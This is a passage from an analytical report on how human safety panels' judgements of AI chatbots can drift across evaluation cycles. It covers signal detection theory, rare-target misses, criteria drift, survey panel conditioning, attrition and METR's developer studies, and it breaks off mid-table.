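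The gain is plausible, but its size is very uncertain because the first audit covered only about five verdicts. The audits of table descriptions were much larger, and quality there ranged from 94% to 100%, with the lowest score in the last round. Annotators who checked answers in conversations had done related work before and scored 97% or more throughout. Improvement seems most likely when people are new to a difficult task. A safety panel in that position may flag more replies in its second cycle simply because it has learned to recognise problems it missed in the first.

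### Blunt judges and reluctant ones

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between how well judges can tell two kinds of case apart and how readily they report one of them. Suppose each reply gives a judge an impression of how harmful it is. Harmful replies give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions from harmful and harmless replies overlap, so the judge has to choose a level above which she flags a reply. Her hit rate, $H$, is the share of harmful replies she flags, and her false-alarm rate, $F$, is the share of harmless replies she flags.

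If impressions within each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the two rates determine her sensitivity, $d'$, and her criterion, $c$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −0.84 for 20%. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two groups. The criterion is the level at which the judge starts flagging, measured from the point halfway between those centres. A positive criterion means she is reluctant to flag, and a negative one means she is quick to flag.

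Suppose a panel flags 80% of harmful replies and 20% of harmless ones in its first cycle. Two cycles later, it flags 60% and 8%:

$$d'_1 = 0.84 - (-0.84) = 1.68 \qquad c_1 = -\frac{0.84 - 0.84}{2} = 0$$

$$d'_3 = 0.25 - (-1.41) = 1.66 \qquad c_3 = -\frac{0.25 - 1.41}{2} = 0.58$$

The panel misses twice as many harmful replies as before, but it can tell harmful from harmless almost exactly as well. Its members now need more evidence before they call a reply harmful, a change known as a criterion shift. The table shows how this panel's results differ from those of a panel that has become less discerning, using 1,000 replies of which 100 are harmful.

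| Panel | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ | Replies flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First cycle | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 260 |
| More reluctant to flag | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 | 132 |
| Less able to tell cases apart | 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0 | 380 |

The unchanged chatbot looks much safer in the second row and more dangerous in the third if we count only flags. Shorter sessions may restore a tired panel's sensitivity, while a reluctant panel needs clearer instructions about how much doubt justifies a flag.

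The formulas also apply to the panel that came to trust the medical chatbot. Its hit rate on the planted errors fell from 70% to 50% and its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1%, so its criterion rose from 0.38 to 1.15 and its estimated sensitivity from 1.81 to 2.31. The members missed more errors because they had become reluctant to object. With only 20 planted errors, though, uncertainty in the hit rate alone gives each value of $d'$ a standard error of about 0.3, so the apparent gain in sensitivity could be due to chance.

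The calculation requires a developer to know which replies are actually harmful, and it assumes that impressions of harmful and harmless replies follow bell curves of equal width. If impressions of harmful replies vary more, a change in criterion alone can change the calculated $d'$.

### When failures become rare

As a system improves, the panel has fewer failures to find, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that imitated X-rays of luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites this roughly fourfold increase as a warning for cancer screening. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* summarises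 later experiments that found the same weakness in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards.

Most of this rare-target effect is a criterion shift. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Each compared searches for rare targets, usually present in 2 to 5% of images, with searches for targets present in about half. Rarity raised the criterion by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity was only 0.13 lower, with an interval (−0.11 to 0.37) that includes zero. The criterion shifted more when the difference in frequency was larger, and professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller than 1.80, because the largest shifts came from small studies and more than half of the eligible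 comparisons lacked usable data.

The shift is partly sensible. If a share $p$ of replies is harmful, the criterion that keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

so a judge should demand more evidence as harm becomes rarer. Suppose 2% of replies are harmful, both kinds of mistake cost the same and $d'$ is 1.68. The best criterion is then ln(49)/1.68 = 2.3, at which the judge would flag only about 7% of the harmful replies. If a miss is 49 times as costly as a false alarm, the best criterion is back at 0. Panel members who simply try to be right as often as possible will therefore drift away from what a safety gate needs, unless someone tells them how much worse it is to miss a dangerous reply.

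Lapses of attention also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of displays. Their main conclusion is the paper's title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Lapses can look like a criterion shift. If the panel with 80% hits and 20% false alarms stops paying attention to a quarter of the replies and lets those through, its rates fall to 60% and 15%. Its criterion rises to 0.39, even though nobody decided to demand more evidence. Unlike a pure criterion shift, the lapses also reduce sensitivity, to 1.29.

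The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find more of the rare ones, but people also raised more false alarms.

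Rarity can also shift judges' criterion in the opposite direction, making them readier to report. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari et al., 2018), volunteers saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and judged whether each was blue. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6% for some volunteers, they began to call more of the in-between shades blue. Warning people about the falling share and paying them to be consistent did not prevent this. Similarly, when clear examples of threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare, volunteers applied those labels to milder cases.

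Differences in feedback explain much of the contradiction. A 2021 experiment led by Lyu reproduced the widening when volunteers received no feedback, and reversed it when they were told after each answer whether it was right. Caruso and colleagues likewise found that feedback after every case strengthened the rare-target effect, by almost one standard deviation.

| Task, with rare targets | With feedback after each case | Without feedback |
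|---|---|---|
| Sorting single items along a scale | More reluctant to report | Readier to report |
| Judging skin lesions | More reluctant | Slightly readier, possibly by chance |
| Finding blast cells in blood | More reluctant, experts included | No reliable change |
| Spotting road hazards | More reluctant | No category widening |
| Matching unfamiliar faces | More reluctant | No rare-target effect |

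The blood-cell result comes from Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. *You shall not pass*, which tested how well people spot fake identity cards, also attributes the misses to a criterion shift. Caruso and colleagues suggest that feedback matters because people keep hearing that "nothing there" was correct and so learn how rare targets are. Without feedback, a long series of "nothing there" answers may make them doubt their own idea of what they are looking for.

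The effect of withholding feedback also depends on the task. When people sorted single items along a continuous scale, from purple to blue or from harmless to threatening, withholding feedback reliably led them to widen the category. When they searched a cluttered scene for a definite object, it mostly just removed their reluctance to report it. Evaluators who rate the harmfulness of replies one by one and are never told the correct answers are therefore more likely to start counting milder replies as harmful. Testers who search long transcripts for one definite failure, such as a leaked password, and find out each time whether they were right are more likely to start missing it. These are predictions from other tasks, since none of the experiments used chatbot replies.

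Either tendency can mislead a gate. Suppose a developer reduces the share of harmful replies from 20% to 2%. A panel that flags 80% of harmful replies (hits) and 20% of harmless ones (false alarms) would flag 32% of all replies before the change and 21% after it, if its standards stayed the same. If the panel became as reluctant to flag as the one with 60% hits and 8% false alarms, it would flag only 9% after the change. If its criterion moved equally far in the other direction, to 92% hits and 40% false alarms, it would flag 41%, and the safer chatbot would look worse than its predecessor.

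A developer who knows the panel's hit and false-alarm rates in that cycle can recover the true share from the share of replies flagged, $r$:

$$p = \frac{r - F}{H - F}$$

For the reluctant panel, this gives (0.0904 − 0.08)/(0.60 − 0.08) = 2%, the correct answer. But when harm is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the developer assumes a false-alarm rate of 7% when it is really 8%, the estimate almost doubles, to 3.8%.

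Returning participants may also judge a new version by the standard they used for the old one. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged images of skin lesions in two blocks, which differed in how common the disease was and whether volunteers received feedback. A block with feedback and few diseased lesions made volunteers more reluctant to report disease in the next block. If a safety panel behaves the same way, people who have just tested a very safe version may miss problems when a later update makes the system worse. However, the blocks followed each other closely, and the effect may fade over the weeks between rounds.

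### Standards that change with the outputs

In a criterion shift, judges change how much evidence they need before calling something harmful, but they don't change what they mean by "harmful". Judges also revise their idea of what counts as a problem, and so start looking for different faults. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this "criteria drift", which is unfortunately easy to confuse with "criterion shift".

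Shankar and colleagues asked nine software practitioners to build automatic checks for a language model's outputs using a tool called EvalGen. The model had to identify and describe up to three well-known people, organisations or other entities in each of 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen searched for checks that matched their grades. Participants had up to 40 minutes and explained their reasoning aloud as they worked.

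Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they had not anticipated, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two, for example, at first rejected any output whose entities were not all proper nouns. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to accept an output if most of its entities were proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes changed "#Nike" to "Nike" and had to rethink whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. One person twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

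Participants had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they were grading by. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because they depended on the outputs. A new model produces new outputs, so it may lead evaluators to revise their criteria again. The study cannot show how common this is, since it involved nine volunteers, all experienced developers who had answered a post about this problem. They were also still developing their criteria, whereas a safety panel normally receives written ones.

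Later work suggests that written criteria do not fully prevent the problem. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared specialists with lay users and found that both groups changed their criteria after reading a model's outputs. The change is more troubling in specialists, who had first set criteria from their own knowledge and might then revise them because they happened to like or dislike what they saw. The study does not establish whether people's standards had changed or whether they were only responding to quirks in those outputs. Showing the same people outputs from a different model would help distinguish the two. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) treats discovering criteria as a normal part of the work and presents a scoring tool that derives them from examples. It adds that the resulting rules must cover every case, including those unlike the examples they were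 derived from.

The standards of automated judges can also shift, but the change is easier to isolate. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a language model scored answers from 0 to 4, then scored them again under instructions to keep the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. The answers, scale and model stayed the same, so the new instructions were the only planned change. A developer can save an automated judge's old instructions and go back to them, but cannot return human panel members to how they were before they saw the last version.

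Criteria drift also complicates the use of $d'$. Suppose a panel learns that a chatbot's cheerful tone makes dangerous medical advice more persuasive, and starts flagging such replies. If the developer scores the panel's verdicts against an answer key from the first cycle, the new flags count as false alarms. The panel's sensitivity then appears to fall, even though the panel has become more perceptive and the answer key is out of date.

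In such a case, the revised standards are better, and forcing the panel back to the old ones would be a mistake, because nobody can list every way a new system might fail before seeing it work. Shankar and colleagues compare their participants to teachers who adjust a marking scheme after reading the first essays, and to judges in court, whose understanding of a rule develops with each case.

But the two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule did so after seeing what the model produced, and the revised rule was easier for it to meet. That may be reasonable for a tool that summarises tweets, whose users can tolerate an occasional common noun. In a safety gate, the same adjustment would mean that the system's own output helped determine the standard it had to meet. If a panel began by rejecting any reply that gave a wrong drug dose and ended by accepting replies in which most of the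 doses were right, the system could pass without becoming any safer for patients.

A panel has grounds to change a standard if it has learned something about harm, such as that a certain phrasing leads patients to stop their medication, but not if it has learned only that the system often fails the existing standard.

When a panel changes its standard, even for the better, its results can't be compared across rounds unless it also applies the new standard to earlier outputs. Suppose a panel flags 12% of replies from the first version under its original rules and 15% of replies from the third under stricter ones. If it then regrades the first version under the stricter rules and flags 22%, the third version is an improvement by the panel's current standard, even though the recorded rate rose. Regrading is imperfect because the panel now knows what to look for in the old replies and may remember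 some of them, but it is still much more informative than comparing 12% with 15%.

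## Panel conditioning: how answering surveys changes later answers

Survey researchers use the term panel conditioning for a change in people's behaviour or answers caused by having answered an earlier survey. For example, a developer might ask a panel every week how often its members check a chatbot's answers, and find that after a month they report checking more. The question may have reminded them to check, or they may have realised that "often" is what a careful person would say.

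If the panel really does check more, it will catch more errors than ordinary users, who get no reminders to check, and the chatbot will look safer than it is for those users. If only the panel's survey answers have changed, it will miss as many errors as before, but this won't be visible in the questionnaire results. Researchers could tell which has happened from logs of what people opened.

Surveys can change what people do. *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Bach and Eckman of unemployed people in an employment panel. Over time, more of them reported joining government job programmes. Official records confirmed that they had joined, and showed that they did so more often than comparable people outside the panel. Each further interview strengthened the effect.

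### How a questionnaire can change its respondents

Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012) argued in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* that social scientists should worry more about panel conditioning. Researchers have proposed several ways it could happen.

After answering a survey question, people may think about the subject, discuss it or look it up. The question can also make them notice that they don't behave as they think they should, and they may then change their behaviour or their answer. A panel member who is asked whether a reply is manipulative may start to notice manipulation she would previously have missed.

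Respondents also learn the procedure. They understand the answer options better, and they may trust the researchers enough to be more honest. But they can learn to finish quickly without thinking much.

Some respondents learn which answers lead to more questions. A respondent who had to describe her job at length in one round might say in the next that she doesn't work, to avoid those questions. If members of a safety panel have to fill in a form for every reply they flag, they have a similar reason not to flag doubtful ones.

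Finally, people remember their earlier answers and may repeat them to be consistent, which can conceal drift. A panel member who recalls approving a reply may approve it again, even though she would object to it if it were new.

### Unemployment that falls with each interview

The US government calculates its unemployment rate from the Current Population Survey. Interviewers contact each household for four consecutive months, stop for eight, and return for four more. So in any month, some households are answering for the first time and others for the eighth. Both groups face the same economy, so their unemployment rates should be about equal.

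They are not. Ahn and Hamilton (2019), in *Measuring Labor-Force Participation and the Incidence and Duration of Unemployment*, found average rates of 6.7% in first interviews and 5.8% in eighth interviews between July 2001 and December 2020. The share of adults in the labour force, meaning those who have a job or are looking for one, was also lower, at 64.0% instead of 65.7%. Multiplying these averages gives a rough picture of 1,000 adults:

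| Reported status | First interview | Eighth interview |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employed | 613 | 603 |
| Unemployed | 44 | 37 |
| Not in the labour force | 343 | 360 |

The unemployment rate falls over repeated interviews even though fewer people report having a job, because people who are not looking for work don't count as unemployed. Halpern-Manners and Warren (2012), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Studies*, reached the same conclusion from the linked records of people first interviewed between 2007 and 2010. Conditioning lowered the rate mainly by leading people to say they had left the labour force. Neither dropout nor a change in interview method explained the result.

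Ahn and Hamilton think people are embarrassed to report being unemployed or working only part-time, and become less engaged with each interview. They therefore consider the first interview the most accurate. This explanation is plausible, but the two rates alone can't confirm it. For a safety gate, the 0.9-point gap is more worrying than it looks, because it is 13% of the original rate.

### A search through 297 questions

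The General Social Survey asks Americans about topics ranging from religion to science. *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (Halpern-Manners, 2013) compared the survey's 2008 answers from 1,536 people who had also taken part in 2006 with those from 1,581 newcomers. The comparison included only people who completed at least two rounds, so that dropout would not distort it. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche later published the analysis as a journal article, *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (2017).

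Experienced respondents and newcomers differed on 35 of the 297 questions at the 5% significance level, when chance alone would produce about 15 differences. Ten remained after a correction for the number of tests. Some differences were large. Only 1.2% of experienced respondents refused to give information about their phone, compared with 7.9% of newcomers, which suggests growing trust. Experienced respondents were also more likely to say that government assistance to Black Americans was about right (54% compared with 44%).

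Returning respondents did 4 to 6 points better on four science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses. None of the four differences was statistically significant after the correction, and some other knowledge questions showed no effect. Still, respondents looking up the answers after the first interview could explain the pattern.

As a check, Halpern-Manners compared the groups on 19 questions that neither had seen before. Only one differed at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce, so the groups were probably comparable to begin with. If conditioning came mainly from respondents learning to trust interviewers, their answers to sensitive new questions should have changed too, but three questions about sexual advances showed no clear difference. Having seen a particular question before may therefore matter more than general experience of being interviewed, although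 19 questions are too few to settle this.

### Opposite effects on sensitive questions

Greater trust should make people more willing to admit to embarrassing behaviour, while embarrassment at their earlier answers should make them less willing. Experiments have found both effects. Cornesse and colleagues report that people who had already answered questions about drunk driving and minor theft were more likely to admit to them a month later. In an experiment led by Torche, earlier questions about alcohol, cigarettes and drugs made people less likely to report using them.

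*Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies* (Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff, 2020) combined 154 comparisons of experienced and new respondents' answers to sensitive questions, taken from 19 reports. On average, experienced respondents gave very slightly less socially desirable answers, but the effect was not statistically significant for attitudes, behaviour or both together.

This is good evidence against a large shift in one consistent direction. It is weaker evidence that interviews don't change individual answers, because positive and negative effects cancel out in an average. A few of the reports found medium or strong effects, in both directions. A developer can't assume that the errors in a particular gate will cancel out, especially if the gate's result depends on one or two questions.

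Burgard and colleagues also looked at the size of the effects regardless of direction. Effects were weaker when more time had passed between surveys, but the number of earlier surveys made no difference. The second result is only partly reassuring, because about half of the comparisons involved people with only one previous interview. The effect of spacing fits the experiment on drunk driving and theft, which found conditioning after a month but not after a year. The experiment on drugs and alcohol, however, still found conditioning after a year.

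### Panels in which little changed

Pew Research Center, which studies American public opinion, tested for conditioning in its own panel, whose members take about two surveys a month. *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) reports the experiment, which began with a survey about news in November 2019. Pew then asked 1,000 randomly chosen members nothing more about news until August 2020, and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys on the subject. New recruits also answered the August survey.

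The researchers found no significant sign that repeated questions made people follow the news more or become more politically active, as they had feared. In the often-asked group, 50% said they followed government and public affairs most of the time, compared with 57% of the rarely asked group. In the rarely asked group, 18% reported discussing politics often, compared with 24% of new recruits. This suggests that one earlier survey on the subject, or simply being in the panel, was enough to change answers to that question.

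Pew Research Center interprets these lower figures as greater honesty, because people tend to exaggerate how well informed they are. It acknowledges that tiredness or haste could also be responsible. Either way, a seven-point gap matters when comparing cycles.

Most comparisons between people who had joined in different years found no difference. None of the 20 comparisons of party identification was significant. In August 2020, 60% of the newest members said they followed government most of the time, compared with 51% to 55% of older groups, but earlier years showed no consistent order. The clearest effect was on voter registration, which was 4 to 7 points higher among established members, probably because the surveys reminded people to register. Voting records showed no corresponding change in turnout.

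NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found even less sign of conditioning in its AmeriSpeak panel. In the brief *Panel Conditioning*, Bilgen and Dutwin (2023) describe a survey on politics and current affairs that NORC repeated after almost a year. In the first round, longer-standing members did not differ significantly from newer ones in political knowledge or interest. Between rounds, people did not become noticeably more likely to skip questions, choose "don't know" or give the same answer to every item in a list, and their opinions did not become more extreme. The brief gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to know how large an effect the study could have missed. Bilgen and Dutwin still advise caution when a survey repeats knowledge questions.

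The experiment by Cornesse and colleagues is more informative for a safety gate because it surveyed people far more often on one subject. Members of a German panel normally answered a survey every two months. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, 5,598 of them also received a ten-minute survey about the pandemic each week for 16 weeks, while a randomly chosen control group of 799 did not. The researchers compared the two groups' answers to the regular surveys over a year and a half.

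| Questions in the regular surveys | Tests | Significant at 5% | Expected by chance | Significant after correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mentioned COVID-19 | 22 | 8 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Also appeared in the weekly surveys, without mentioning COVID-19 | 29 | 6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Unrelated to the weekly surveys | 61 | 7 | 3.1 | 0 |

The effects were therefore few, modest, and almost all related to the subject of the extra surveys. People who took the weekly surveys felt less personally threatened by COVID-19, by 0.81 points on an 11-point scale, and thought themselves less likely to catch it, but they were slightly more concerned about the disease in general. A safety panel might similarly come to find individual replies less alarming while worrying more about AI, so a developer can't correct the answers to every question by the same amount.

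The experiment probably understates the effect of joining a panel, because everyone in it was already experienced. Even the newest members had received ten earlier invitations. The experiment measured how answering many more surveys affects an established panel, and any effects of the first few surveys would have been the same in both groups. The strict correction for multiple tests may also have made some real effects statistically non-significant.

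Subject matter seems important in other panels too. Toepoel, Das and van Soest (2009, *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning*) asked 981 trained respondents and 2,809 fresh ones nine questions of different types, and found conditioning only in knowledge questions.

### Online workers who have done the task before

Many researchers recruit participants from websites where people complete short paid tasks, and some of these workers have already taken part in very similar studies. In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015) tested whether this experience affects results by asking people to repeat 12 psychology tasks after a few days, a week or a month. Each task compared groups who received different versions of the materials.

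The average difference between groups fell from 0.82 to 0.63 standard deviations, according to Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*. That is a fall of 23%. Since the number of participants needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, a researcher would need

$$\left(\frac{0.82}{0.63}\right)^2 \approx 1.7$$

times as many experienced participants as new ones. The fall was greatest among people who received a different version the second time. They may have recognised what the experimenters were comparing, or answered with the earlier version in mind, but the study did not establish the reason.

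Zwaan, Pecher and colleagues (2017), in *Participant Nonnaiveté and the reproducibility of cognitive psychology*, found no such decline when online workers repeated nine tests of perception, memory and language after three or four days. In one test, people had to identify the middle letter in a row, which takes longer when the letters around it differ. Participants often responded faster the second time, but the effects were as large as before, whether or not the materials had changed.

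Two features of the nine tests may explain the contrast. Each person experienced every condition, so the researchers could compare people with themselves. Participants also could not easily guess what result the researchers expected or change their reaction times to match it. A safety study can rarely hide its purpose this way, since its questions usually ask about harm. It can still ask each participant to judge the old and new versions side by side, but it is not known whether that alone would be enough.

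The 12 tasks whose effects weakened more closely resemble a common kind of gate, in which a panel judges one version in the first cycle and its successor in the next, so every member switches conditions. If the difference between the versions shrank by the same 23%, a true rise in harmful replies from 10% to 14% would appear as a rise of about 3 points. The developer would underestimate the change whether the new version was worse or better.

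### How far the survey evidence applies to safety judgements

None of these studies asked people to judge the safety of an AI system, so applying them to a safety gate takes some inference. The null results from Pew and NORC apply best to general questionnaires, such as background questions about participants' opinions, because their panels move from topic to topic while a safety panel keeps returning to the same one. The COVID-19 questions in the German experiment are a closer match, and more than a third of the tests on those questions showed a difference before correction.

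Other differences should also affect the size or direction of conditioning:

| How a safety panel may differ from a survey panel | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Cycles are weeks apart | Stronger conditioning |
| Participants spend hours with the system | Stronger, in a direction that depends on their experience |
| Participants learn whether their verdicts were right | Verdicts move towards the developer's answer key, and rare harms may get fewer flags |
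| Participants earn a fixed sum per reply, and each flag requires extra work | Fewer flags |
| Participants earn a bonus for each problem found | More flags, including false alarms |
| Questions name particular harms | More flags for those harms, perhaps fewer for others |
| Participants judge a machine instead of reporting their own behaviour | Less distortion from embarrassment |

Survey studies and user studies sometimes take similar amounts of participants' time. Sixteen ten-minute surveys add up to 160 minutes, and participants in the month-long trial of friendly chatbots talked with the model for 100 to 200 minutes. But those conversations gave them much more to react to than a questionnaire does, and the 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in the Active Site trial took far more time than any of the survey studies. In trials like these, most of the change probably comes from using the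 system, through habituation or over-reliance, rather than from answering questions about it.

Embarrassment can still affect what participants report about themselves. Someone may readily say that a chatbot is manipulative but hesitate to admit, week after week, that she is lonely without it. Judging by the unemployment figures, she could report this loneliness less often over time even if she remains just as attached to the chatbot.

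The most important difference is probably that the questions show participants what counts as harm. Suppose participants judge in the first questionnaire whether each reply flatters the user, encourages dependence or discourages a second opinion. Someone who had never thought of flattery as a safety problem would then know to look for it. This resembles the way experienced respondents did better on the knowledge questions, and it should make a returning panel flag more of these replies.

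Much of this learning should happen during the first cycle, so the largest jump would come between the first and second. Participants may take longer to learn to avoid extra work, because they have to discover how much of it each flag creates. A panel could therefore flag more replies in its second cycle and fewer in each one after that, even if every version of the chatbot were equally safe.

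## Who stays in the study and who is left to recruit

A panel's results can change even if no member changes an answer, because the people who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot for a month and 20 of them report that it harmed them, for example by making them more anxious. Ten of those 20 leave before the next cycle, and everyone else stays. If the remaining 90 people give the same answers as before, the reported rate falls from 20% to

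$$\frac{20-10}{100-10}=\frac{10}{90}\approx 11\%$$

The chatbot now appears to do little more than half as much harm, although neither it nor any participant has changed.

Attrition was only 10% here, so a reader couldn't detect the problem from the overall figure. If ten people had left at random, about two of them would have been harmed participants, and the harm rate would have stayed at 20% (18 of 90). Attrition can also make a system look worse, but less easily when harm is uncommon. If ten of the 80 unharmed participants had left instead, the harm rate would have risen only to 22%.

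A developer can check for this by comparing the latest answers of the 90 people who stayed with their own earlier answers. Their rate was already 11% in the first cycle, so the apparent improvement disappears. But the check fails if people leave because of something that happened after the first cycle. Someone who reported no harm in the first month, became anxious in the second and then quit would count as an unharmed person who left. The check also leaves the current rate among the original 100 people uncertain, since it is 10% if all ten who left have recovered and 20% if none has.

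The result of an uplift study can also depend on how researchers count participants who drop out, as it did for one task in the Active Site trial.

### METR's two studies of software developers

People can also decline to join a study, or keep part of their work out of it. METR had both problems when it repeated a study of AI and programming, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

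In the first study, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects. They listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second study began in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that carry out programming work largely on their own. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks.

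| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First study | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI seems to have gone from hindering participants to helping them, although both of the later confidence intervals include no effect. But METR called the new data "an unreliable signal", mainly because some participants and tasks were missing.

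More developers than before said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. METR's study therefore lost the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It believes rising expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals and that the lower pay probably contributed. Because expectations and pay changed together, the study cannot show how many of the missing developers would have joined at the old rate.

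Those who did join held back some of their work. When METR asked them, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. To see how this distorts the result, suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 50% on the other five. The average saving is 30%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks on which AI helps most, the average for the remaining seven is

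$$\frac{5\times 10\%+2\times 50\%}{7}\approx 21\%$$

Some developers also failed to finish tasks when METR did not allow AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the longest tasks, the recorded times without AI are too short, and AI appears to save less than it does. Developers who used agents often did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

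METR concludes that its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds developers up. That conclusion is convincing for the refusals and the withheld tasks, both of which remove cases where people expected AI to help most. It is less certain for the agent users, whose time records could err in either direction. METR thinks developers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

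Higher pay might bring some of the missing people back, but it could be expensive. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because a language model estimated the salaries. The survey also had a selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

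*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later METR pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. Every participant had eight hours to speed up the same program, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Participants could not withhold difficult tasks, and they had less reason to refuse to take part. But the comparison measures how much better one model is than the other, not how much either adds to what people can do alone.

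### Why the returning developers' result is not pure drift

In the second study, the returning developers' estimated time saving was 14 percentage points larger than the new developers'. The two confidence intervals imply that this gap is only about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The gap is therefore weak evidence of participant drift, even though the returning developers had been through the experiment before.

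The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the first study. METR recruited the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, where AI may be more or less useful. The returning group consisted of the ten of the 16 original developers who were still willing to do some work without AI. They may also have become better at using AI since the first study, or slower without it from lack of practice.

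An outside reanalysis of METR's published data by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, shows how much such differences could matter. TFD estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. For the developer whom AI seemed to help most, the estimated reduction was 25%. The returning group had only ten people, so a few such developers could account for much of the gap even if nobody had changed between the studies.

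The reanalysis does not establish that this happened, because TFD did not separate the results for returning and new developers. It also chose the one-hour cut-off after noticing that higher cut-offs gave larger differences, and did not estimate the uncertainty.

TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing people and tasks. If half were missing and AI would have helped them about as much as it did in the most favourable cases in the data, the overall saving would rise from 6% to 20%. TFD presents this as an exploration and not a best guess. The increase comes entirely from an assumption about people and tasks that nobody observed, but it shows that selection could plausibly hide most of the effect.

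### Separating attrition from panel conditioning

A developer can compare returning and new participants on the same version at the same time. Any gap between the two groups then can't be due to differences in version or date, but it could come from panel conditioning, attrition or both. *Can I Use a Panel?* (Das, Toepoel and van Soest, 2007) works out how far the data can separate these two causes.

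Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether the chatbot has harmed the participant. In the second cycle, let $R$ be the share of returning participants who answer yes and $N$ the share of fresh participants who do. Let $N_s$ be the share of returning participants who would have answered yes if this had been their first cycle. Then

$$R-N=\underbrace{(R-N_s)}_{\text{panel conditioning}}+\underbrace{(N_s-N)}_{\text{attrition}}$$

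Nobody can observe $N_s$, because the returning participants have already taken part. But the fresh sample represents the whole population, including the kind of people who would leave. If a share $w$ of the population would stay in a panel, $N_s$ must lie between two limits:

$$\max\left(0,\frac{N-(1-w)}{w}\right)\;\le\; N_s\;\le\;\min\left(1,\frac{N}{w}\right)$$

The lower limit is the result if as many of the leavers as possible would have answered yes, and the upper limit is the result if as few as possible would have.

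In the chatbot example, 90% of the panel stayed and 11% of those who stayed reported harm. Suppose 20% of fresh participants report harm. The limits for $N_s$ are (0.20 − 0.10)/0.90 = 11% and 0.20/0.90 = 22%. Panel conditioning may therefore have had no effect, or it may have lowered the reported rate by as much as 11 points. Attrition may have lowered the rate by 9 points or raised it by 2.

To get a single answer, the developer has to assume something about why people left:

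| Assumption | $N_s$ | Panel conditioning | Attrition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leaving is unrelated to what people would answer in the second cycle | 20% | −9 points | 0 |
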